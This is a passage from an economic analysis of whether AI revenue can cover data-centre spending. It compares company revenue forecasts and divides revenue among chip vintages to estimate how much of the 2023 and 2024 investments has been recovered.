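| Anthropic: $195 billion in 2028 | $50 billion | $99 billion | $195 billion |
| OpenAI: $125 billion in 2029 | $40 billion | $58 billion | $85 billion |

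The companies' forecasts are more modest than Amodei's. At the growth rates they forecast, the two developers' combined run rate would be about $370 billion at the end of 2028. If they kept their present market share of roughly three fifths, the industry's run rate would be about $630 billion, between Bain's path and Amodei's. Only Amodei's path comes close to the nearly $1 trillion a year that the 2026 and 2027 vintages together require.

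The companies' forecasts have been unreliable too, usually because they were too low. All-In Predictions records a forecast that Anthropic's revenue would be about $35 billion in 2027, and the company earned nearly that much in the first nine months of 2026.

### Checking old vintages

Before 2028, we can already test the claim that revenue will cover the spending, because the chips from 2023 and 2024 have used up much of their working lives. The rough calculation here combines Cahn's and Exponential View's figures in a way that neither of them has done.

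Cahn's method required $200 billion of lifetime revenue for the 2023 vintage and $600 billion for 2024. Exponential View put AI revenue outside China at $110 billion for the year to June 2026. If revenue had grown 2.8-fold a year until then, it was about $14 billion in the year to June 2024 and $39 billion in the year to June 2025. The third quarter of 2026 adds about $46 billion, so customers have paid roughly $209 billion since the middle of 2023.

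Each period's revenue has to be divided among all the vintages of chips in use at the time. Otherwise, the $195 billion earned since mid-2024 counts towards both the 2023 and 2024 requirements, although much of it came from chips that companies bought in 2025 and 2026. With this double counting, revenue seems to clear the 2023 requirement, and the $195 billion seems to cover a third of the 2024 one.

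The simplest rule is to divide revenue among the yearly vintages of data centres in proportion to their cost. Cahn's method puts that cost at $100 billion for 2023, $300 billion for 2024, $420 billion for 2025 and $750 billion for 2026. If each vintage starts work in the middle of its year and lasts five years, then in the year to June 2025 the 2023 vintage made up $100 billion of the $400 billion in use, so it gets a quarter of that year's $39 billion in revenue.

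| Vintage | Required lifetime revenue | Covered, with double counting | Revenue after division | Covered, after division | Working life used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $200 billion | 105% | $40 billion | 20% | 65% |
| 2024 | $600 billion | 33% | $79 billion | 13% | 45% |

When today's revenue is divided between them, both vintages are far behind the revenue they need. The 2023 equipment would need another $160 billion in its last 21 months, but its share of today's revenue is about $13 billion a year.

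Several of the inputs could be wrong. If revenue before mid-2025 was twice the estimate, coverage rises from 20% to 32% for the 2023 vintage and from 13% to 18% for the 2024 vintage. If a quarter of the equipment serves its owners' own products, coverage rises to 27% and 17%. Cahn's figure for 2023 is also too high for a calendar year, because it used Nvidia's run rate late in a year of fast growth. However, newer chips do more work per dollar, so splitting revenue among vintages in proportion to cost probably overstates coverage for the older ones. None of these corrections alone brings either vintage close to its schedule.

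The result can hold even though the H100 repaid its owner in about seventeen months, because the owner collects rent from AI developers, who in 2023 and 2024 paid much of it with investors' money. Owners of early chips could do well before the industry as a whole had earned back the cost from customers. The developers' investors covered the difference, and their return depends on future revenue from later models.
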